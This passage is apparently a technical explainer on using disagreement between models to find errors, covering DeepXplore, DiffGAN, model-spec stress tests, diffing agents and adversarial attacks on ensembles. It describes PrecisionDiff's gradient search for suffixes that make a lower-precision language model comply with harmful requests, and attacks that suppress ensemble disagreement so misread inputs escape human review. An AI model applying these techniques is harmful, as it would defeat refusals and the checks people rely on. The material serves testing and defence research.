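The slope of this expression at $z=0$ is $p_{new}/2 - p_{old}(K-1)/K$, so the minimum lies on the side of disagreement only if $p_{new}$ is more than $2(K-1)/K$ times $p_{old}$. This factor should be 1, and with two classes it is, but with ten classes it is 1.8. With ten classes, the critic therefore wrongly agrees on any input that is between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the new data as in the old.

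A critic trained in this way can understate the discrepancy and so make the bound too low, which is the mistake the bound is supposed to prevent. Marchant and colleagues designed a substitute without this flaw, and it found a larger discrepancy than the existing ones in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. The old substitute had still produced bounds that held 98.9% of the time in ordinary cases, so the shortfall can't have mattered much there. It should matter most when old and new data overlap heavily, because inputs that occur in only one of them are far from the threshold. Marchant and colleagues also tested adversarially chosen new data, and their substitute was considerably more robust in those tests.

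### Scoring a single answer

These methods all estimate a model's error rate over a whole set of inputs, but a user usually wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong. The March 2026 paper *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* addresses this by giving the answer to a second language model and measuring how low a probability that model assigns to it.

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a question and the beginning of an answer, the second model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the first model's answer consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and the second model gives them probabilities $p(t_i)$, each based on the question and the tokens before it, the cross-model perplexity is

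$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i)\right).$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and each city name is one token. If the second model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 2%, "Canberra" has a perplexity of 1.25 and "Sydney" has a perplexity of 50.

Cross-model entropy measures how uncertain the second model is at each position in the answer, using the entropy formula given earlier for ensembles. For a one-token answer, the entropy is the same whichever token the first model chose, whether "Canberra" or "Sydney". High perplexity with low entropy means that the second model gave a high probability to a different answer. If both are high, the second model spread its probability over many tokens, so the high perplexity is weaker evidence of an error.

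Neither score requires the second model to write anything, so there is no need to compare two written answers, which rarely use the same words even when both are correct. The scores probably predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did because a model can be confident in a mistake that a different model may not make.

Perplexity does not measure how often answers are wrong, so a tester needs at least some labelled questions to decide the threshold above which answers need checking. The score also depends on the second model's knowledge and habits. A correct answer will score high if it states an obscure fact that the second model hasn't learned, and it may score high if its wording is unusual. If both models have learned the same falsehood, a wrong answer will score low, just as the 40 unanimous errors in the earlier example added nothing to the disagreement rate.

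## Searching for inputs on which models split

The comparisons described so far use whatever inputs the tester already has. Good models answer nearly all of these inputs in the same way, so most of the inputs don't help find disagreements. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) worked with two classifiers of handwritten digits with accuracies of 99.26% and 99.50%. The two gave different labels to only 82 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. To find more such cases, a tester can collect many more images or have a computer construct them.

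### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to search for inputs on which neural networks disagree. Its tool adjusts the input and keeps the networks' weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights. For each pixel of an image, the gradient shows which way to change the pixel to raise a chosen score, and the tool takes many small steps in that direction. It needs full access to the networks' weights to compute the gradient.

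The search goes as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled input to which all the networks give the same label, $c$.
2. Choose one network, $j$, at random.
3. Choose a neuron that no test input has activated so far. (Neurons are the small computing units that make up a network, and one counts as activated if its output is above a threshold.)
4. Change the input slightly, so as to raise the other networks' confidence in $c$, lower network $j$'s confidence in $c$, and raise the output of the chosen neuron. Make only changes that keep the input realistic.
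5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until network $j$ gives a different label from the others. Save the input and start again with another one.

The score that the tool tries to raise in step 4 is

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$ on input $x$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The tester sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to decide how much the second and third terms count.

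Suppose three classifiers each give "car" a probability of 90% for a photograph. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no reward for neurons, the score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the photograph changes the probabilities to 85%, 88% and 30%, the score rises to 0.85 + 0.88 − 0.30 = 1.43, and the third classifier has probably switched to another label.

Without the first term, the search would often find images that confuse all the networks at once. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian and colleagues with 10,000 adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Only 18 made the two digit classifiers under test disagree.

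Realistic changes differ by type of data. For photographs, Pei and colleagues let the tool brighten or darken the whole image, cover one small rectangle, or add several tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the tool could add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's permissions and components) but not remove any, so that the app would still work.

The researchers tested three networks on each of five kinds of data. The table shows how many splitting inputs the tool found for each network from 2,000 starting inputs.

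| Data | Networks | Splitting inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Video frames from a moving car | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Safe and malicious PDF files | networks with 2, 3 and 4 hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Safe and malicious Android apps | three networks of different sizes | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

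The tool took about a second on average to find each input on a laptop. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the tool made the picture slightly darker.

The networks' agreement on the starting input substitutes for an answer key. Darkening a picture of a road doesn't change where the road goes, so the network that changed its answer is probably the faulty one. But if all the networks were wrong about the original picture, the one that changed its answer may be the only one that is right. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) observed that using several networks as the oracle missed wrong answers that the networks shared and flagged several inputs that the tested networks had handled correctly.

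Pei and colleagues also tested how similar two networks can be before the search fails. They compared LeNet-1, trained on 60,000 digits, with altered versions of itself and allowed 1,000 steps per starting image. The search needed 257 steps on average when the training sets differed in size by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. It found nothing when they differed by one image. When the networks differed by one filter in each layer, the search needed only 70 steps. The researchers did not test a change of random seed alone, which would be the most useful comparison for someone testing retrained copies.

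### The dispute over neuron coverage

The reward for activating unused neurons is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, which software testers use to judge how thorough the tests are. Code coverage doesn't help with neural networks because almost any input runs every line. Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage on all 15 networks with ten random inputs, which activated no more than 34% of the neurons in any network. They proposed instead measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. They expected raising it to lead the search to varied faults rather than many versions of the same one.

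Their own results give this idea little support. In three experiments with digits, including the reward raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of inputs on which the models disagreed by 10 to 14%. The inputs became 7 to 30% more diverse by the researchers' measure, the total change in pixel values from the starting image. But the tool could only brighten or darken these images, so a higher score mostly means a bigger change in brightness.

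Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated. When Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and used a threshold of 0.75, the entire MNIST test set activated only 57.7% of LeNet-1's neurons. Sekhon set the threshold to 0 and activated all of them with two images, but could still find many more splitting inputs. Reaching 100% coverage therefore does not mean a tester has found most of the faults.

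Researchers have since proposed many replacements. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these, a 2023 measure called Neural Coverage (NLC). NLC has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Adding tests can therefore lower it. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

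NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If the inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer of each network contributed more than 89% of the total, although the measure was supposed to represent all the layers.

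The original neuron coverage does not have these flaws, since an activated neuron stays on the list whatever tests follow. But Kim and colleagues' broader objection applies to it too. They argue that high coverage is not the same as success at finding faults, because a test set made up entirely of rare cases could reveal many faults while covering little of the network's ordinary behaviour. They also cite an earlier study by Harel and colleagues, which found that raising the original neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and can even coincide with finding fewer faults.

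DeepXplore can search for inputs on which the networks disagree without using neuron coverage. In the experiments with digits, it found more of these inputs when coverage was turned off by setting $\lambda_2 = 0$. The search then has no pressure to find different kinds of disagreement, but the tester can reward variety directly.

### Searching without access to the weights

DiffGAN, built by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, rewards variety and needs only the probabilities that the models output. It can therefore be used on a model available only as an online service, if the service reveals those probabilities. DiffGAN starts with an image generator, a network that turns a list of 100 numbers into a picture resembling its training images. A genetic algorithm then looks for lists that produce useful pictures. It begins with 100 random lists, scores the picture from each, keeps the best lists, and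 combines and alters them to make the next generation.

Each image gets two scores. The first is the distance between the two models' output probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. The second measures how much the image differs from those already found to split the models. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers, searching with the first score alone found 109,146 images that split the models. Using both scores found only 80,700, but they were over three times as diverse on one standard measure.

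The researchers compared DiffGAN on eight pairs of classifiers with DRfuzz, an earlier tool that alters existing images. In the same amount of time, DiffGAN found on average about four times as many images on which the two classifiers in a pair disagreed.

### One language model at two precisions

Text is harder to search than images because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Wang and colleagues nevertheless adapted gradient search to language models in PrecisionDiff, the tool behind their comparison of one model at different numerical precisions. Each input is a harmful request followed by a suffix, a short string of extra tokens, and the search changes only the suffix. It tries to reduce

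$$\mathcal{L}(f_{low}(x),\, y_{comply}) + \mathcal{L}(f_{high}(x),\, y_{refuse}),$$

where $f_{low}$ and $f_{high}$ are the lower-precision and higher-precision versions. The first term is small if the lower-precision version is likely to begin a compliant reply, and the second is small if the other version is likely to begin a refusal. At each step, the gradients suggest replacement tokens, and the tool keeps the best of 512 candidate suffixes.

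Wang and colleagues tried this on 50 harmful requests, with up to 500 steps for each. The table shows how often they found a suffix that made the lower-precision version comply while the higher-precision version refused. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats for fractional numbers, but the researchers treated BF16 as the higher-precision reference. INT16 and INT8 store whole numbers in 16 and 8 bits.

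| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |

(No share of exactly 50 requests comes to 91.5%, so that figure probably rests on slightly fewer.)

The models in these tests ran at temperature 0, and when the researchers loaded the same model twice at the same precision, the outputs matched bit for bit, so sampling noise cannot explain the splits. The researchers also ran the search with sampling turned on for Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Success rates were between 90% and 100%, but sampling noise makes those figures harder to interpret.

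The search could also produce the reverse split, with FP16 refusing and BF16 complying, so neither format is always safer. Within 200 steps, it found the reverse split for 52 to 72% of requests, compared with 62 to 92% for the original split.

The percentages are the share of requests for which the search found a splitting suffix. With up to 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, the tool could try up to 256,000 suffixes for each request. In a comparison limited to 200 steps, PrecisionDiff found a splitting suffix for 72% of requests on Vicuna and 68% on Llama-2, while random search found one for 2% on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. An ordinary jailbreak search, which tries to make only one version comply, split the versions for 50% of requests on Vicuna and 8% on Llama-2.

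### When the rule is unclear

All of these searches use splits to look for faulty models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) instead uses them to look for faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Developers use these documents in training, so an unclear or contradictory rule can push different models towards different answers.

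The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests for which no reply could fully satisfy both. For each request, they also made two variants in which the user clearly favours one of the values. One request asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

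Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible responses, scored from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then matched each answer to the closest one. The researchers computed the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and took the larger as the disagreement for that scenario. For example, five models with scores of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 2, while scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 give about 0.5. A standard deviation of at least 1.5 counted as high disagreement.

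Zhang and colleagues then checked whether answers from the five OpenAI models among the twelve complied with OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three language models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole specification and graded each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. One of these graders, o3, was also among the five models tested. The researchers flagged an answer if most graders did not judge it compliant. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

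| Scenarios | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers call violation in a scenario "frequent" when all five models fail, so the word refers to the number of models, not how often such scenarios occur. The rate of frequent violation was 4.6 times higher in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly than in random scenarios. A second comparison sorted scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. The rate was 0.7% at the low end and 9.7% at the high end, over 13 times higher. The paper's claim that frequent violations are 5 to 13 times more common when models disagree comes from these two results.

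When all five models respond in very different ways and every response breaks some rule, the rules may leave no acceptable response, since if they were clear, one of the models would probably have got it right by luck. For example, OpenAI's specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to avoid giving dangerous information. For some requests that could come from a legitimate researcher, a model that answers breaks the second rule and a model that refuses breaks the first. Retraining a model would not fix this, but a clearer specification might.

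Other rules are vague rather than contradictory. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed market forces. The graders found that both replies fell short of the objective point of view the specification calls for, but the specification doesn't define what an objective answer to that question would be. A specification may also be too coarse to separate a good answer from a poor one. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons from household items, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. All of their replies passed, although only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

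The graders' disagreements point to the same problem. Each pair agreed on only 68 to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.42. One model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One grader passed it because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because the omissions made it inaccurate. The researchers read many such cases and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules rather than careless grading.

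This also weakens the main result. The 5.1% figure counts ambiguous answers as violations and depends on graders who often disagree about what the specification means. Requests that are hard for the models may also be hard for the graders, which would raise both the disagreement between the models and the number of flags. Because the researchers compared one score per model, sampling noise could account for some of the models' disagreement. The examples of contradictory rules are better evidence than the ratio, because anyone can check them against the specification.

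A split can still come from a faulty model or from its protections. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, while Claude 4 Sonnet was willing to help. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a filter Anthropic added to Opus to block biological threats. In another case, larger models refused a harmless request for code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature, apparently because of the feature's name, while smaller ones complied. A tester has to read the request, the replies and the relevant part of the specification to tell these cases from a fault in the rules.

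### Agents that look for differences

A fixed method of generating prompts can only find the kinds of difference its designers had in mind. In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind described "diffing agents", which are language models that choose their own prompts to compare two other models. An agent can request up to five replies to each prompt from both models, guess how they differ, and test the guess with new prompts. After at most ten rounds, it reports a difference or reports that it found none.

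The agent could mistake sampling noise for a difference between the models, since it sees only a few replies to each prompt and can try many prompts. The team therefore instructs the agent to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. A difference must appear in repeated replies and on several prompts, and it must predict what the models will do on new prompts. The agent must also state when the difference occurs.

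The team tested these instructions by giving the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported was false. The team describes the rate of false reports as generally low. The same agent proposes and confirms each difference, and the team expects that using separate agents for these jobs would reduce false reports substantially.

The team also planted known differences. It gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as to reply in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. Another language model checked each prompt and added the instruction only if the condition was met, so the copies were otherwise the same. The agent received half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the condition, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. In one run, it earned full marks for reporting that model A answered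 short English prompts in French but switched to English for prompts over about 180 characters.

The agent was generally better at identifying a changed behaviour than the conditions that triggered it. Rare conditions should be the hardest to find, because the agent has to come up with prompts that meet them. For instance, one copy used British spelling only in reply to prompts with spelling mistakes, but none of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained any. One run missed this change and instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

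Access to a second model clearly helped with subtle changes. In one test, the altered model used the opposite of its normal indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could compare it with the original noticed the change in indentation, but not the condition that triggered it. An agent that saw only the altered model reported that its stories called nearly every dog and cat "Barnaby", which may well have been true, but the original model may do the same. Across the changes and conditions in this experiment, the agent with two models almost always scored higher.

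### What the search selects for

Such searches tend to find inputs near a decision boundary, the line between inputs that a model labels one way and those it labels another. Two accurate classifiers have nearly the same boundaries, and they split on inputs in the narrow gaps between those boundaries. DeepXplore stops as soon as one network changes its label, so it usually saves an input that has only just crossed that network's boundary.

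The number of splitting inputs a search finds is a poor measure of how often the models disagree in use. The count depends mainly on how long the search runs. For the pair of digit classifiers that disagreed on 82 of 10,000 test images, DiffGAN found about 5,000 images on which they split in an hour and more than 10,000 in three hours. Zhang and colleagues report that at least one pair of models differed significantly in over 220,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, but they wrote those scenarios to force difficult choices. To estimate a disagreement rate for ordinary use, a tester needs a random sample of ordinary inputs.

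A search for disagreement also favours unrealistic inputs, because the training data does little to determine how a model should respond to them. DiffGAN removes images that look unlike real ones, using two automatic filters. Three people then examined samples of its output for six pairs of classifiers and judged 71 to 91% of the images valid, so between 9 and 29% were not. Some of the invalid digits were an even blend of two numbers or showed no number at all. Such an image has no correct label, so a split on it proves nothing. An optimised suffix is also unlikely to appear in an ordinary conversation, but an attacker could add one deliberately. Realism therefore matters less when the tester is worried about attacks. (Most attackers would want the opposite of a split, a prompt that defeats every version of a model.)

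With language models, many of the differences are real but harmless. The Google DeepMind team ran its agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and had another model choose the three most interesting findings for each pair. Even these included an extra line break at the end of every reply and a preference for a different, equally valid way of computing Fibonacci numbers. One finding that did concern safety was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added an unrequested suicide helpline number when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.

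Harmless differences can also hide the one that matters. The team tested its agent on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman, for example when suggesting what to wear to a wedding. This version also gave shorter answers than the original, used less formatting and mentioned less often that it was an AI. The agent reported all these other differences but never the assumption about gender. The team thinks it missed the assumption because the altered model's training had changed too many other things. A developer comparing a new release with the previous one could easily have the same problem, since an update often changes the style of a model's answers along with their content.

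## Disagreement under deliberate attack and among defended variants

Someone attacking an ensemble usually wants an input that every model gets wrong in the same way, because then there is no disagreement to detect. Comparing models may still help a defender by showing in advance which inputs are easiest to attack, or by exposing an attack that fools only some of the models.

### Disagreement before an attack

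Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five ways of scoring how typical an image is of its dataset. Three of the scores connect disagreement with vulnerability:

- Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change they could find that makes a classifier switch to another label. They measured size as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.
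- Ensemble agreement is how closely the output probabilities of several models match.
- Retraining distance is how much one model's output for an image changes when the model gets further training on other data.

Carlini and colleagues computed the scores for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The scores were strongly correlated overall, so an image on which the models agreed tended to need a larger change before a classifier got it wrong. On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and with the models' average confidence. On the three smaller datasets, it correlated very strongly with retraining distance. They think this is because both scores measure how far an image is from the decision boundary, since an attack moves the image towards the boundary and retraining moves the boundary.

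This result is encouraging for comparing retrained copies, but the models in the ensemble also differed in size and training data, so it does not show the effect of changing only the seed. To measure retraining distance, Carlini and colleagues continued training the same model, because training a new one from scratch added so much randomness that the rankings became unstable. A single pair of copies trained with different seeds is therefore probably a poor guide to which inputs are vulnerable.

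There were also clear exceptions. Models classified the digit 1 in MNIST with very high confidence, yet a small change could turn it into another digit. The ensemble also gave confident, consistent answers on some odd training images that lay close to the boundary, such as a shirt that looked like a dress, which the models had apparently memorised.

More importantly, a correlation shows only which inputs tend to be safer than others, and even the safest may be easy to attack. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and averaged their outputs. The ensemble was right on 93.2% of unaltered pictures, but on only 6.1% after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given their individual error rates, all three classifiers must have been right on at least 74.5%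 of the unaltered pictures. The attack therefore succeeded on most of the pictures they had originally agreed on.

### Transfer

An attack transfers if an input built to fool one model also fools another. In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) divide attacked inputs by whether they fool both of two models, only one, or neither. They point out that two fooled models can give different wrong answers. The table shows the possibilities for an altered picture of a cat.

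| Model A | Model B | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | No, and the attack has failed |
| dog | cat | Yes |
| dog | fox | Yes |
| dog | dog | No, although the attack has fooled both |

A tester can't tell the first row from the last by checking whether the models agree, because they agree in both. In the other two rows, disagreement can expose the attack even if the ensemble's combined answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "cat", and A gives "dog" 95% and "cat" 5%, while B gives "dog" 40% and "cat" 60%. The average is 67.5% for "dog", so fooling A was enough to fool the ensemble, but the models still disagree.

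Pang and colleagues note that attacks transfer more easily between similar models. This is a problem for testers who compare retrained copies, because one attack is more likely to fool every copy.

An attacker who has the weights of all the models can search for one small change to an input that pushes them all towards the same wrong label, so she doesn't have to rely on an attack transferring from one model to another. DeepXplore's search uses gradients in much the same way, but tries to make the models disagree.

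Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that a model's uncertainty first rises as an attack pushes an image towards a wrong label, then falls as the attack continues. For an ensemble, this makes sense because the members don't all change their answers at the same time. Disagreement should therefore be highest partway through an attack, and an attacker can reduce it by continuing.

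### Training models to disagree

Since ordinary copies tend to fail together, some researchers have trained ensembles whose members react differently to altered inputs. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained several networks together to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ln p_n(y\mid x) \;+\; \lambda\cdot\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m}\sum_{k} p_n(k\mid\tilde x)\,p_m(k\mid\tilde x).$$

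Here $p_n(k\mid x)$ is the probability that network $n$ gives to label $k$ for picture $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is the usual training loss, which is small when the networks give the correct label a high probability. The second term is their average agreement on $\tilde x$, which is $x$ with a little random noise added. As in CAPA, agreement means the chance that two networks would draw the same label. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

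The second term penalises agreement even when both networks are right about the noisy picture. This encourages them to have different decision boundaries, while the first term keeps them accurate on ordinary pictures.

In use, the ensemble rejects a picture if the networks agree too little:

1. Each network ranks the labels, with 0 for the most likely, 1 for the next, and so on.
2. For each label, the system adds up the ranks from all the networks.
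3. If the smallest total is above a threshold, the system flags the picture as a possible attack. Otherwise it gives the label with the highest total probability.

For CIFAR-10, Bagnall and colleagues used five networks and a threshold of 5. If four networks rank "cat" first and the fifth ranks it third, the total for "cat" is 2 and the system accepts the picture. This rule is quite lenient, because the system would still accept the picture if all five networks chose different labels but each ranked "cat" second.

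The next table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of all pictures that the system accepted and then labelled wrongly. The attacker had full access to the ensemble in every row but one.

| Pictures | Flagged | Accuracy on accepted pictures | Accepted and labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.6% | 83.9% | 15.4% |
| With harmless random noise | 39.2% | 83.9% | 9.8% |
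| Attack in one large step | 99.8% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| Attack in many small steps | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| DeepFool, which stops when the label changes | 42.6% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| C&W, which continues past that point | 68.1% | 6.3% | 29.9% |
| C&W, by an attacker unaware of the defence | 6.4% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Attack in many small steps, also aimed at agreement | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |

The system detected 68.1% of pictures altered by the C&W attack, which other researchers had recently used to defeat ten detection methods. But it also flagged 39.2% of pictures with harmless noise, so it would raise many false alarms on slightly noisy photographs. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the system flagged only 6.4% of the C&W pictures, hardly more than the 4.6% of unaltered ones, and mislabelled half of the rest. The attack had evidently transferred to most of the networks.

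The system flagged DeepFool less often than C&W, even though DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which should leave more disagreement. This may be because the networks had learned to disagree about altered pictures, and DeepFool's changes were much smaller, averaging 0.03 compared with 2.3 for C&W.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Bagnall and colleagues tried one in the last row, altering each picture to raise both the networks' error and their agreement. Detection fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, but the attack also fooled the networks less often, so the share of pictures accepted and labelled wrongly was still about half. The adaptive attack gained little by this measure only because the simpler version had already been so successful.

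### Diversity among the wrong labels

Pang and colleagues tried to reduce transfer by encouraging the networks to differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong labels, so that they could still agree on the correct answer. Suppose three networks each give a photograph of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog. The first divides the other 30% equally among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. All three answer "dog", so their disagreement rate is zero. But a change that pushes the first network towards "frog" should have less effect on the others, which give that label no probability.

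To measure this diversity, they list each network's probabilities for the wrong labels and scale the list to a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $M$, and the diversity is $\det(M^{\top}M)$. For two networks, this equals $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if the networks favour the wrong labels in the same proportions and 1 if they have no wrong label in common. Training rewards the quantity

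$$\alpha H(\bar p) + \beta \log\det(M^{\top}M),$$

where $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the networks' average probabilities. Pang and colleagues proved that the second term does nothing without the first, because the best solution would then be to put all the probability on the correct label, leaving none to divide among the others.

The diverse ensemble was about as accurate as an ordinary one on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures (93.4% against 93.2%). The attack that had left the ordinary ensemble with 6.1% accuracy left the diverse one with 31.0%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where an attack half that size left the ordinary ensemble with 10.1% accuracy and the diverse one with 14.8%. Attacks on one network in the diverse ensemble also transferred less to the others. The diversity score could also help detect attacks, but the attacks in that test weren't designed to keep the score at its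 normal level.

Those accuracy figures came from an attack of only ten steps, each one tenth of the largest change allowed. If the attack starts from the original picture, it can change a pixel by the full amount only if all ten steps move that pixel in the same direction. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), other researchers later ran more steps and found that the ensemble was less robust than it first appeared. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-evaluates a series of published defences, also has a section on this one.

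### Combining several defences

If different defences stop different attacks, combining them might stop nearly all attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on three combinations, using adaptive attacks with full access to the models.

The first, feature squeezing, measures disagreement between a single classifier's outputs for the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the outputs differ too much, the system flags the picture. In its inventors' tests against attackers unaware of the defence, feature squeezing distinguished attacked pictures from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy.

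The second combined a general classifier of handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Disagreement among them was supposed to indicate an attack. The third combined three detectors designed by separate research groups and flagged a picture if any of them did.

He and colleagues defeated all three. The table shows the average size of the change their attacks needed, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The unprotected figures for CIFAR-10 differ because the underlying classifiers differed.

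| Combination | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks somewhat harder, but the researchers considered the required changes still very small. (An attack on the CIFAR-10 version of feature squeezing needed a smaller change than one on its strongest part. The search had probably missed smaller changes in the single-defence test, since each figure is only the smallest change it found.)

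The attacks also removed the disagreement that the first two defences relied on. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's outputs for the different versions of an attacked picture differed by 0.168 on average, compared with 0.225 for the original pictures, so the attacked pictures looked more normal than the originals by this measure. The general classifier and every applicable specialist agreed on the attacker's chosen digit.

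Transfer helps explain why the third combination added so little. Pictures built to evade only the detector of Gong and colleagues also evaded the one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time, so the second detector was almost no further obstacle. The rate in the other direction was only 21%. Warren He and colleagues suggest that transfer between defences may be one reason combinations don't work better.

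### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker can sometimes do harm by making an ensemble's members agree, without changing the ensemble's answer. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever the members disagree about it. If the ensemble has already misread a scan, an attacker who makes the members agree on that reading could keep the scan from reaching the doctor.

Ledda and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on several ways of estimating uncertainty. One was a deep ensemble of five separately trained neural networks, with the variance of their predictions as the estimate. Another was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times, switching off random parts each time, and measures how much the predictions vary.

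One attack reduced the variance directly, and another pushed all the predictions towards the label that was already most likely. Neither lowered accuracy, so a tester who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed them. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the attacks reduced the deep ensemble's variance to about $10^{-6}$. The variance for networks trained with dropout started at a similar level but fell only to about $10^{-4}$.

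The researchers also gave models trained on CIFAR-10 a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 pictures and 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100. Without an attack, the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar pictures. After a strong enough attack on those pictures, the deep ensemble was more uncertain about the familiar ones, so a system that rejected uncertain inputs would have rejected the wrong pictures first.

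Ledda and colleagues conclude, to their surprise, that the deep ensemble was the least robust method they tested. One likely reason is that an ensemble uses the same five networks every time, so the attacker knows which models to bring into agreement, whereas dropout effectively creates different networks on each run. The researchers call their results preliminary and suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust.

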